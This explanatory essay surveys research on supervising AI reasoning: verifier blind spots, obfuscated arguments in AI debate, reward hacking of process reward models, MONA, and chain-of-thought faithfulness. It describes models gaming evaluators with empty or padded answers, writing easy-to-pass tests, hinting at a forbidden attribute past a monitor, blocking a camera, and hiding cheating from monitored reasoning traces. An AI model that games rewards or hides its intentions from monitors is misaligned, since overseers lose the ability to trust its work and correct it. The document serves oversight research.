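VGB's main guarantee requires an exact check of finished answers, but real checkers may have a blind spot, a kind of error that they miss every time. Suppose a model writes 10,000 candidate solutions, of which 10 are correct, 100 contain an error in the checker's blind spot, and 9,890 contain only other errors. Each time the checker runs, it catches 90% of those 9,890, independently of earlier runs, and it never rejects a correct solution.

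| Number of checks | Correct solutions accepted | Blind-spot errors accepted | Other errors accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 989 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 8.3% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | 0 | 9.1% |

The first few checks help a lot, but no number of them can raise the share of correct solutions above 10 in 110. Writing more solutions doesn't help either, because doubling the pool doubles both the correct solutions and the blind-spot errors. Backtracking would also leave the share unchanged, since the sampler would still visit flawed solutions at the rate set by their high final scores. KataGo's search had the same problem with rings of stones, which its network misjudged in almost every line of play.

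Adding a checker with a different blind spot works much better than rerunning the original. If the new checker runs after the third check and catches 90% of all the remaining errors, about 10 errors from the original checker's blind spot and 1 other error survive. The share of correct solutions then rises to about 48%, which 500 more runs of the original checker couldn't achieve.

Checking every step can also reject correct solutions. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a correct 50-step solution passes a check only about 60% of the time, and passes all of three independent checks 22% of the time. Solutions with an error the checker can't detect pass just as often, so the false alarms leave fewer solutions to choose from without making them any more reliable.

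### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

A judge who has no blind spot can also fail to find the flaw in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) ran into this problem while testing AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters defend opposing answers and break their arguments into smaller claims, until the dispute comes down to one claim that a human can judge. The hope was that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

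In experiments with human debaters and physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and they describe a general recipe:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support your answer if it were true.
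3. Assume that it's true, and repeat.

If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that they are all true is about one in 1,000. The debater has then almost certainly assumed something false, but may not know what.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number with no known factors. A standard test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but working out which would mean solving a very hard factoring problem. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest one. They had no such way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones in their physics debates.

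Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Researchers who mapped two honest arguments found around 30 claims in less than half of each. To favour the right side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which the researchers considered unreasonable to expect.

Checking claims at random works only if there are enough flaws to find. If one claim in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it. If 100 of the 1,000 are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 88%. Barnes and Christiano therefore think people can trust an argument only if it's small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that many claims would have to be false before the conclusion failed.

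A judge could instead look at how the debater reached its conclusion. An obfuscated argument differs from the debater's real reasons, so a mismatch seems like a useful warning sign. But rejecting every mismatched argument would also exclude some honest explanations. An expert may reach a correct conclusion through intuition built up over years, then have to construct a different argument that a layperson can follow.

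### Making the prover point to the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing who has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to state reasonable probabilities. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
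2. The prover states whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains or loses points according to the size of the difference and whether it predicted the direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from there. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

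Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can estimate that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then assigns each subclaim a 90% probability of being true, but assigns zero probability to all ten being true.

The prover now has to find a mistake in these estimates. If it bets that some subclaim's probability is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. Being unable to locate the flaw protected the prover in ordinary debate, but here it prevents the prover from gaining points on average.

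Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover strategy, some estimator keeps the prover's average gain from wrong answers small while using only moderately more computation than the prover. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim can also win against any estimator, but only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

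Suppose two thirds of published studies support a drug. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the conclusion is stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A chain of reasoning is much less stable. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the claim certainly false, so ρ is 10.

This difference determines how much the protocol saves. If each claim splits into ten subclaims at each of three levels, an argument has 1,000 basic claims. If ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to get a useful signal. If every claim is essential, ρ is 10 and training needs on the order of 1,000 debates, about one per basic claim. A correct but unstable argument will lose unless the prover can find a stable argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest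 that debaters could instead use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims.

The result is also not yet a practical training method. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The proof's procedure for constructing the estimator needs the true answers, so the proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training will find one. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The protocol still needs experiments with language models.

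The last round also depends on the human judge. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of false claim, a prover that learns this can steer the debate towards such a claim and bet that the estimator's probability for it is too low. The estimator would then lose points for correctly doubting the claim.

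## What happens when a model is trained against step scores?

Reinforcement learning exploits an evaluator's errors more than best-of-n sampling does, because each update trains the model to write more of what the evaluator scores too highly. Similarly, adversaries trained against KataGo learned to reach positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly.

Suppose a trick that fools the evaluator appears in one answer in 100,000. A search that picks the best of 1,000 answers will find it on about 1% of problems, however many problems the search works through. The search would need about 69,000 answers per problem to have a 50% chance of finding it. Now suppose that in training, each update doubles the odds of the trick once it has appeared. After 17 updates, the trick appears in more than half of the model's answers, and after 20, in about 91%.

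A model in training can also change its answers to suit the evaluator. It can write more or fewer steps, move the boundaries between them, or leave out the solution. Selection alone can favour such answers only if the model already writes them.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used the same process reward model to select answers and to train another model. Using it to select from 1,024 answers per problem raised accuracy on the MATH dataset from 42.4% for a single answer to 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. But when they trained the other model on the reward model's scores in the usual way, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the trained model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

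Majority voting also stops protecting against errors when a model is trained against it. One experiment in *ScalePRM* rewarded a model for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with an answer key. After 150 updates its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### A perfect score for one sentence

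In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using step scores as its only reward. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths contest for school pupils. For each problem, the model wrote several solutions, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Tiwari and colleagues used the correct answers only to track accuracy.

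They trained with two publicly available evaluators. The Skywork evaluator estimates the chance of success after each step, so its score for the last step served as the reward. The Qwen evaluator looks for the first error, so the reward was its lowest step score.

Training against Skywork's evaluator raised the reward from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at only 3–4%. With Qwen's evaluator, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. By then the model's whole answer was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so an evaluator that checks for errors does not penalize it.

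The model trained with Skywork's evaluator wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out what had raised their scores, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the maths. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, while the untrained model averaged 0.25, so wording accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain probably doesn't reflect correct reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

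The contest problems were far too hard for such a small model, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment therefore shows how high step scores can go without correct answers, but it doesn't show that step scores are useless for training. Cheng and colleagues got real improvements from them with a stronger model and easier problems.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these evaluators detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. When they edited existing solutions in another test, both evaluators mostly ignored changes of wording, as they should, but often missed an invented assumption or a solution that belonged to a different question. That conclusion seems too harsh for Qwen's evaluator, whose score dropped by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question were changed so that the solution no longer fitted.

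The rewording results also show that a test on ordinary solutions can understate how much style affects an evaluator's scores. Rewording usually changed the scores of ordinary solutions by less than 0.1, but it lowered the scores of the trained model's solutions by 0.17. The trained model had apparently learned to exploit a preference for style that the first test barely detected. The comparison is imperfect because the first test used a larger version of Skywork's evaluator.

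Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of text that raise the score of a flawed solution when added to it. These strings worked very well on the smallest evaluator, slightly on Skywork's larger one and not at all on Qwen's, even though Qwen's was the one that gave a perfect score to an empty answer. This is probably because an added string leaves the faulty step in place, so the lowest score stays low, while a model in training can drop every step that might be faulty.

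### Changing the steps to suit the score

A reward formula has to turn the verdicts on separate steps into points, and the experiments in *ScalePRM* found a different exploit for each formula. One formula was

reward = 0.6 × (final verdict) + 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps),

where the final verdict is 1 if the evaluator accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. The model responded by splitting its work into ever more trivial steps. On a problem about number bases, it wrote 19 steps after 80 updates and 39 after 270. Both solutions reach the correct answer, but one step in the longer version merely observes that a number written in base b is a number in base b.

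Adding trivial steps to a solution raises its reward only slightly, but training can magnify the difference. Suppose the evaluator marks two of the 19 steps as wrong. The share of correct steps is 17/19, which earns 0.358 points. Twenty extra trivial steps raise the share to 37/39, which earns 0.379. The training procedure compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences between their rewards by the spread of those rewards. If the evaluator accepts all 16, only their step shares differ, and the division magnifies those differences.

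Another formula divided each step's points by the number of steps. The model then put its entire solution into a single step, which earned full points.

Scoring only the final verdict didn't prevent exploitation either. The models learned to append an easy, unrelated problem and solve that instead. Asked how many minutes a walk with a coffee stop would take, one model answered 2.5 (the right answer is 204), then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received full marks. Evaluators that judged each step before giving a verdict were giving perfect scores within 50 to 100 updates. An evaluator trained to give only a final verdict did so at about update 400. In every case, accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

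The researchers stopped the appending with simple format rules that gave no reward unless a solution contained exactly one answer and nothing after it. They also used an evaluator that explains its judgement of each step, and took only its final verdict as the reward. Trained this way, the model averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on an answer key and 34.5% before reinforcement learning.

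So a learned evaluator can train a model better than an answer key, at least over a run of that length. This may be because the evaluator rejects some right answers reached by bad reasoning, which an answer key accepts. The lead is modest, and part of it comes from small tests. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the difference was about one problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had less success. According to Cheng and colleagues, its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1 lists process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. The danger behind that judgement, for which they also cite the report, is that a model in training will exploit rewards produced by a neural network. For R1-Zero, a related model, DeepSeek instead used verifiable rewards, which depend on a rule such as whether the final answer matches the answer key. Such a rule doesn't evaluate the steps, but it leaves the model no learned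 evaluator to exploit.

### Taking the lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues blame much of the exploitation on how training assigns credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Suppose a sound step scores 0.9, a trivial one 0.95 and a wrong one −0.5.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.90 |
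| Four sound steps and ten trivial ones | 13.1 | 0.90 |
| Three sound steps, one wrong step and ten trivial ones | 11.7 | −0.50 |
| Ten trivial steps and no solution | 9.5 | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding so strongly that a padded wrong solution gets three times the reward of a short correct one. If training uses the lowest step score instead, padding a correct solution doesn't increase its reward, and the wrong solution gets the lowest reward.

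One solution from their training runs had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps with several errors. Under the sum, the planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six calculation steps received negative credit. Training therefore made planning more likely and calculation less likely, and the model soon planned without calculating. For one trigonometry problem, it wrote seven headings, the last for adding up the results, but did not calculate any results.

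Cheng and colleagues' alternative, min-form credit, gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score. Later steps get nothing, since they can't make the lowest score any lower. To do this without rewriting the training code, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight:

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The weights add up to 1, and when T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. They set T to 0.1, so if three steps score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.9, the weighted scores are almost exactly 0, −0.5 and 0. Each step's credit is, as before, the sum of its own weighted score and those of later steps, so the first two steps get −0.5 and the third gets 0.

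With this change, training on step scores alone stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The model's average on the five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 48.3%. (The paper gives 49.3%, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%.) Training on an answer key also produced an average of 48.3%, but it needed about three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

Around update 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to exploit the weakness in the last row of the table, where an answer with no solution gets the highest minimum. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The evaluator reads a solution from the beginning and scores each step without seeing what comes next, so a harmless first step gets the same score even if it is also the last. The same thing happened in every run that relied on step scores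 alone. Using the minimum had delayed the collapse from update 25 to update 270.

### Checking the final answer too

The obvious way to prevent empty answers is to check whether they contain the right result. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and added a point each time the model got one of those right. Training then remained stable, and the average rose to 53.3%.

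Most of that gain came from a single benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and either kind of reward alone scored 60%. On the other four, the combination averaged 46.0% and the answer key alone 45.3%. But the combination also outscored the answer key with two other starting models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the benefit probably isn't just chance on one benchmark.

The outcome still depends on the balance between the two rewards. In a run with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues then tried withholding the point from solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program couldn't detect.

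A stricter rule, outcome gating, counts the step scores only if the final answer is verified:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (score for the steps).

In the table above, this would reduce the reward for ten trivial steps and no solution from 9.5 to zero. It wouldn't stop the model from padding correct solutions if the step scores are still added up, because the padded solution would score 13.1 and the unpadded one 3.6. Gating therefore works better when the reward is the lowest step score, which is 0.9 for both correct solutions. Under the gate, the step score can still lower the reward for a right answer with faulty reasoning.

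The drawback is that a failed attempt gets no reward, however good its early steps were. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and writes eight solutions per update, all eight will fail 92% of the time. The problem then provides no training signal, even though feedback on single steps would help most on hard problems. Adding the two rewards, as Cheng and colleagues did, keeps that feedback but leaves more room for exploitation.

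None of these experiments tests outcome gating on its own. The closest is a method in *ScalePRM* that credits a step only if the verdict on that step agrees with the verdict on the solution. It neither penalises correct steps in failed solutions nor rewards wrong steps in successful ones. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%. However, both verdicts came from the learned evaluator. Without a penalty for extra steps, the model's solutions kept getting longer, and the evaluator found few errors in very long solutions, so the rule had little to filter out.

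### Training the evaluator to give the right reasons

Outcome gating works only when a program can check the answer, so it can't be used for essays or most advice. For those tasks, developers often use an evaluator that reads two responses, writes out its reasons and picks the better one. They usually train it only on whether its choice matches a person's.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that evaluators can make the right choice for poor reasons. In one case, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a game called Tips. Human experts preferred the second response, partly because the first was too long and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second response, but it cited the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. It gave none of the experts' four reasons, while the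 larger model o3 gave three.

Wang and colleagues therefore had to turn reasons into a reward. They split the experts' comments into separate points and used a language model to match these with the evaluator's reasons, at most one to one. The reward is

(score for the reasons) × (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0).

The score for the reasons is higher when the evaluator lists the matching ones first. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the evaluator lists three, and its first and third match the experts'. The fraction of listed reasons that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. The score is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of expert reasons, (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the first and second reasons had matched instead, the score would have been 0.5.

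They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter evaluator, one with this reward and one on its choices alone.

| | Before training | Trained on choices alone | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' reasons matched | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Rewarding one copy of the model only for its choices made its reasons worse. During training, it was right about as often as the copy trained on reasons, so tracking only accuracy would have missed the difference. On two harder benchmarks for evaluators, the copy trained on reasons averaged 84.6% and the other averaged 80.3%.

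Wang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with each copy. The better-reasoned evaluator raised the chatbot's score on creative-writing prompts from 62% to 69%. On a set of hard prompts, the score rose from 19% to 21%, which is within the margin of error. This is encouraging evidence that an evaluator with sounder reasons is better for training. However, the comparison is between two finished chatbots, so it doesn't establish how much a chatbot could be trained against either evaluator before it began to exploit it.

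The reasons can be exploited too. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the evaluator made choices that contradicted the reasons it had written. Their formula also leaves some room for padding, because an extra reason at the end of the list can raise the score but never lower it. The score can't exceed 1, which limits the damage. The method also needs experts to write down their reasons, which is a more practical obstacle. The benefit carried over only weakly to a new kind of task, creative writing, where the share of matched reasons rose from 23.9% to 25.3%.

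### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

Even with all these repairs, training still credits early actions for what happens later, so it will reinforce an early action that makes a later evaluation easier to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove that credit in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in situation s that maximises

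r(s, a) + γr(s′, a′) + γ²r(s″, a″) + …

The first term is the immediate reward, and the others are the rewards for later actions in later situations. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces all the later terms with one:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, and makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer expected each action to help.

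In one of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used invented loan applications. A language model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the rewrite. A second model, the monitor, penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. They constructed the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow gives the right decision 70% of the time and nationality gives it every time.

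Suppose a right decision earns one point. After a neutral rewrite, the model averages about 0.7 points if it decides by cash flow. After a rewrite that hints at nationality in a way the monitor misses, it can earn the full point. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the rewrite with the difference, so it reinforces hinting. Under MONA, the only reward for the rewrite is the monitor's score, which is the same in both cases.

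The results matched this reasoning. Under both methods, the model almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's accuracy fell sharply. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it praised a Welsh applicant's finances and questioned an English applicant's. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

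This experiment tests the removal of later rewards more than approval. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention it.

MONA works only if approval is a forecast rather than a measurement of later results. Another version of the experiment calculated approval by giving each rewrite to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The hints came back because the copy responded to the rewrite's tone. Process reward models have the same problem when their step labels come from a model's own completions, because those labels contain the later results that MONA is designed to exclude.

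MONA also doesn't help when a single action is overrated. A chatbot that flatters its user gets approval immediately, without needing a plan. The sentence that got a perfect score from Qwen's evaluator is another example. If the overseer scored each step only for correctness, MONA would still favour a trivial step at 0.95 over a sound one at 0.9. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge whether a step makes progress, and a trivial step makes almost none.

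### What a forecast costs

A model trained on an overseer's forecasts misses good actions whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later realized it was brilliant. An overseer who forecast its value would have given it a low score, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

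The dispute over this trade-off is older than MONA. In 2022, the research organisation Ought argued for supervising how an AI system works instead of the outcomes it achieves. Steven Byrnes objected that this may limit the system's capabilities. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it may. They expect MONA to allow more capable systems than imitation does, because an overseer can recognise a good plan without being able to think of it, but they agree that, almost by definition, MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning.

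However, measured reward can differ from true value. In another of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

The disagreement comes down to how often a surprising success is real. Suppose a system can choose among three actions:

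| Action | Overseer's forecast | Measured result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar good move | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Brilliant surprise | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exploit | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

MONA picks the familiar move. Training on results picks one of the other two but doesn't distinguish between them. If a share q of these surprising moves are exploits, their average true value is 0.9 − 0.8q, which is higher than the familiar move's value as long as q is below 37.5%. In Go, q is zero because the rules determine who has won. If an exploit is damaging enough to have a true value of −10, the threshold drops to just under 3%. So Byrnes's objection is strongest where results are easy to verify and failures do little harm, and the case for forecasts is strongest where neither is true.

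Developers can also combine the two methods by crediting each action with the rewards from the next few steps and using the overseer's forecast for everything beyond that. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a simple grid world where a program earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game once it detects a box going in, so a program that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Programs that took more future rewards into account were more likely to block the camera. But when the forecasts were poor, a program that considered only the next action often failed to push in even one box, while a somewhat longer horizon let it do the task without blocking the camera.

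Better forecasts would reduce the loss in performance, but the overseer needs a source for them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest consulting a research team or a prediction market, and warn that experts can bring the exploit back. In the loan example, traders might notice that a rewrite hints at nationality and correctly predict that it will earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing why the traders expected it to score well.

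Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they considered detectable and limited in effect. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, and to consider MONA if monitoring might miss some failures and even rare hidden ones would be unacceptable.

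## Does written reasoning stay truthful once it is scored?

People often monitor a language model by reading its reasoning trace, because a plan to cheat can be easier to recognise than cheating in the final output. Process evaluation also uses the trace. Both rely on the assumption that the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which it does.

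A reasoning trace can be valid in every line and still be unfaithful, as when a student copies the roots from the answer key and then writes out a flawless factorisation.

### Looking for causes that the trace leaves out

Nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it directly with the trace. As *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains, researchers therefore usually infer unfaithfulness from inconsistent behaviour. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and yes again in a separate conversation when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. Each trace gives plausible reasons, but something neither trace mentions, such as a tendency to answer yes, may have decided both answers.

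Another test is to change the trace and let the model continue from there. In the theatre problem, a researcher could replace "360 + 80 = 440" with "360 + 80 = 450". If the model still answers 300, the written sum may not have influenced the answer, or the model may have noticed the error and corrected for it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a study of this kind by Lanham and colleagues, who found that the trace's influence on Claude models' answers varied greatly between tasks.

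Researchers can also plant a cause and see whether the trace mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If the hints change 40 answers and 10 of those traces acknowledge them, the rate is 25%.

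*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, it found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces also tended to be longer than faithful ones.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably more faithful.

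Young tested DeepSeek-R1 again and got an acknowledgement rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. He thinks his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and that the model itself may have changed. The higher rate therefore does not establish that models have become more honest since 2025.

The measured rate also depends on the judging method. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of language models to judge the traces that had no keyword match raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, gave the 69.7% above. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method, with 98.9%, and seventh by Sonnet's judgement, with 68.3%.

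When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 79.4% of the traces mentioned it, compared with 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Chance may explain part of that gap, because answers changed in only 650 of 5,976 attempts with the earlier-conversation hint. If 150 of those changes were unrelated to the hint, and none of their traces mentioned it, the rate for the other 500 would be 46%.

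So traces may disclose rule-breaking more often than giving in to social pressure, which would help a monitor that looks for cheating. But Young also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time. That figure may be more relevant than the averages, because a monitor mainly has to catch models that have learned to cheat.

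The trace is still a better source than the explanation a user sees. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of Young's traces contained an acknowledgement of the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement seems too strong, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a reply that just gives a letter isn't necessarily evidence of suppression.

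A trace doesn't have to be fully faithful to be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. Suppose a model writes that it will copy the expected output from a test file because the user is in a hurry, but the hurry didn't influence it. The trace is unfaithful about the motive, but a monitor still learns about the copying. A trace can also be entirely true and leave out the one fact the monitor needs.

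### A chess model whose reasoning came apart from its moves

Training can make a reasoning trace less faithful even when nobody scores the trace. In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025) taught chess to Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a language model that was initially very weak at the game. They first trained it to imitate examples, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on its answers, which a chess engine had checked.

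The experiment compared two main kinds of training example. In one, the model saw a board and had to name the best move immediately. In the other, it had to give the best line of play for the next four to six plies, then estimate how much that line would change the engine's evaluation. Both large training runs used 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words), including smaller amounts of other chess data. Reinforcement learning on about 16,000 problems followed.

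The researchers then tested each model on 400 problems of each type. For open-ended move choices, they ranked the legal moves from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They also had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rate the reasoning from 1 to 10 for efficacy, efficiency and faithfulness, which meant that the final move agreed with the reasoning. The reasoning quality below is the average of the three ratings.

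| Measure after reinforcement learning | Trained on best moves | Trained on lines |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen moves that were legal | 98% | 93% |
| Average rank of the legal moves | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Picked the best of five moves | 60% | 57% |
| Picked the worst of five moves when asked to | 58% | 62% |
| Moves mentioned in the trace that were legal | 83% | 88% |
| Reasoning quality (5.7 for both before reinforcement learning) | 2.2 | 5.3 |

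The two models played about equally well, though the one trained on best moves was slightly better. But that model's reasoning traces often did not lead to the move it chose. Its three ratings averaged 2.2, so its faithfulness rating was below 5 even if the other two were as low as possible. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that the reasoning of the model trained on lines of play stayed largely faithful.

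They suggest that learning whole lines taught the model how positions develop and what they are worth, so its written analysis could help it choose a move. The other model may have settled on a move before writing its analysis, so it didn't need the analysis to choose. Reinforcement learning probably wouldn't have corrected this, because a good move earned the same reward whatever analysis came before it.

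The individual statements in the model's traces became more accurate even as the traces explained less. Before reinforcement learning, 48% of the moves the model mentioned were legal, compared with 83% afterwards. A step evaluator that checked only whether each move was legal would therefore have scored the later traces higher.

The benefit of training on lines is less certain than the large runs suggest. In smaller, 15-million-token runs, reasoning quality fell from 5.0 to 2.4 after training on lines alone and from 5.6 to 3.5 when the researchers added other data. The corresponding runs on best moves ended at 2.2 and 2.9. But a third large run, which used best moves and then lines, played best overall and kept a reasoning quality of 5.3. All the runs used the same starting model. The faithfulness ratings look reasonably sound, since they correlated at 0.68 with one human expert's ratings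 of 96 samples, higher than for the other two qualities.

### Reading a trace and rewarding it

Traces can become unfaithful on their own, and scoring them can add to the problem. *CoT Monitoring*, by Baker and colleagues (2025), found that penalising bad intentions in a model's trace can hide the intentions without removing the behaviour.

Incentives explain why this can happen. Suppose honest work on a programming task earns 0.6 points on average, while cheating by exploiting a faulty test earns 1. Developers can leave the reasoning trace unscored, subtract 0.8 points when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the trace, or use the trace to find and repair the faulty test.

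| What the model does | Trace unscored | Penalty on the trace | Test repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats, and the trace reveals it | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cheats, and the trace does not reveal it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

When the trace is not scored, training favours cheating, but the model gains nothing by hiding the cheating from its trace. If cheating is penalised when the trace reveals it, the model does best by cheating without revealing it. After the repair, honest work gets the highest reward, and a misleading trace still gains the model nothing.

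The last two columns use the same monitor and trace. In one, the monitor's verdict becomes part of the score the model learns to raise, while in the other, people use the verdict to find out what is wrong with the score. Similarly, METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's traces to see how far it could trust its own time-horizon estimate.

The main case for leaving traces unscored is that scoring them could remove evidence a monitor needs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a trace may contain information that training rewards a model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. A monitor that reads the trace can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person for review. If developers reward the trace for looking harmless, the model learns to make the trace look good too.

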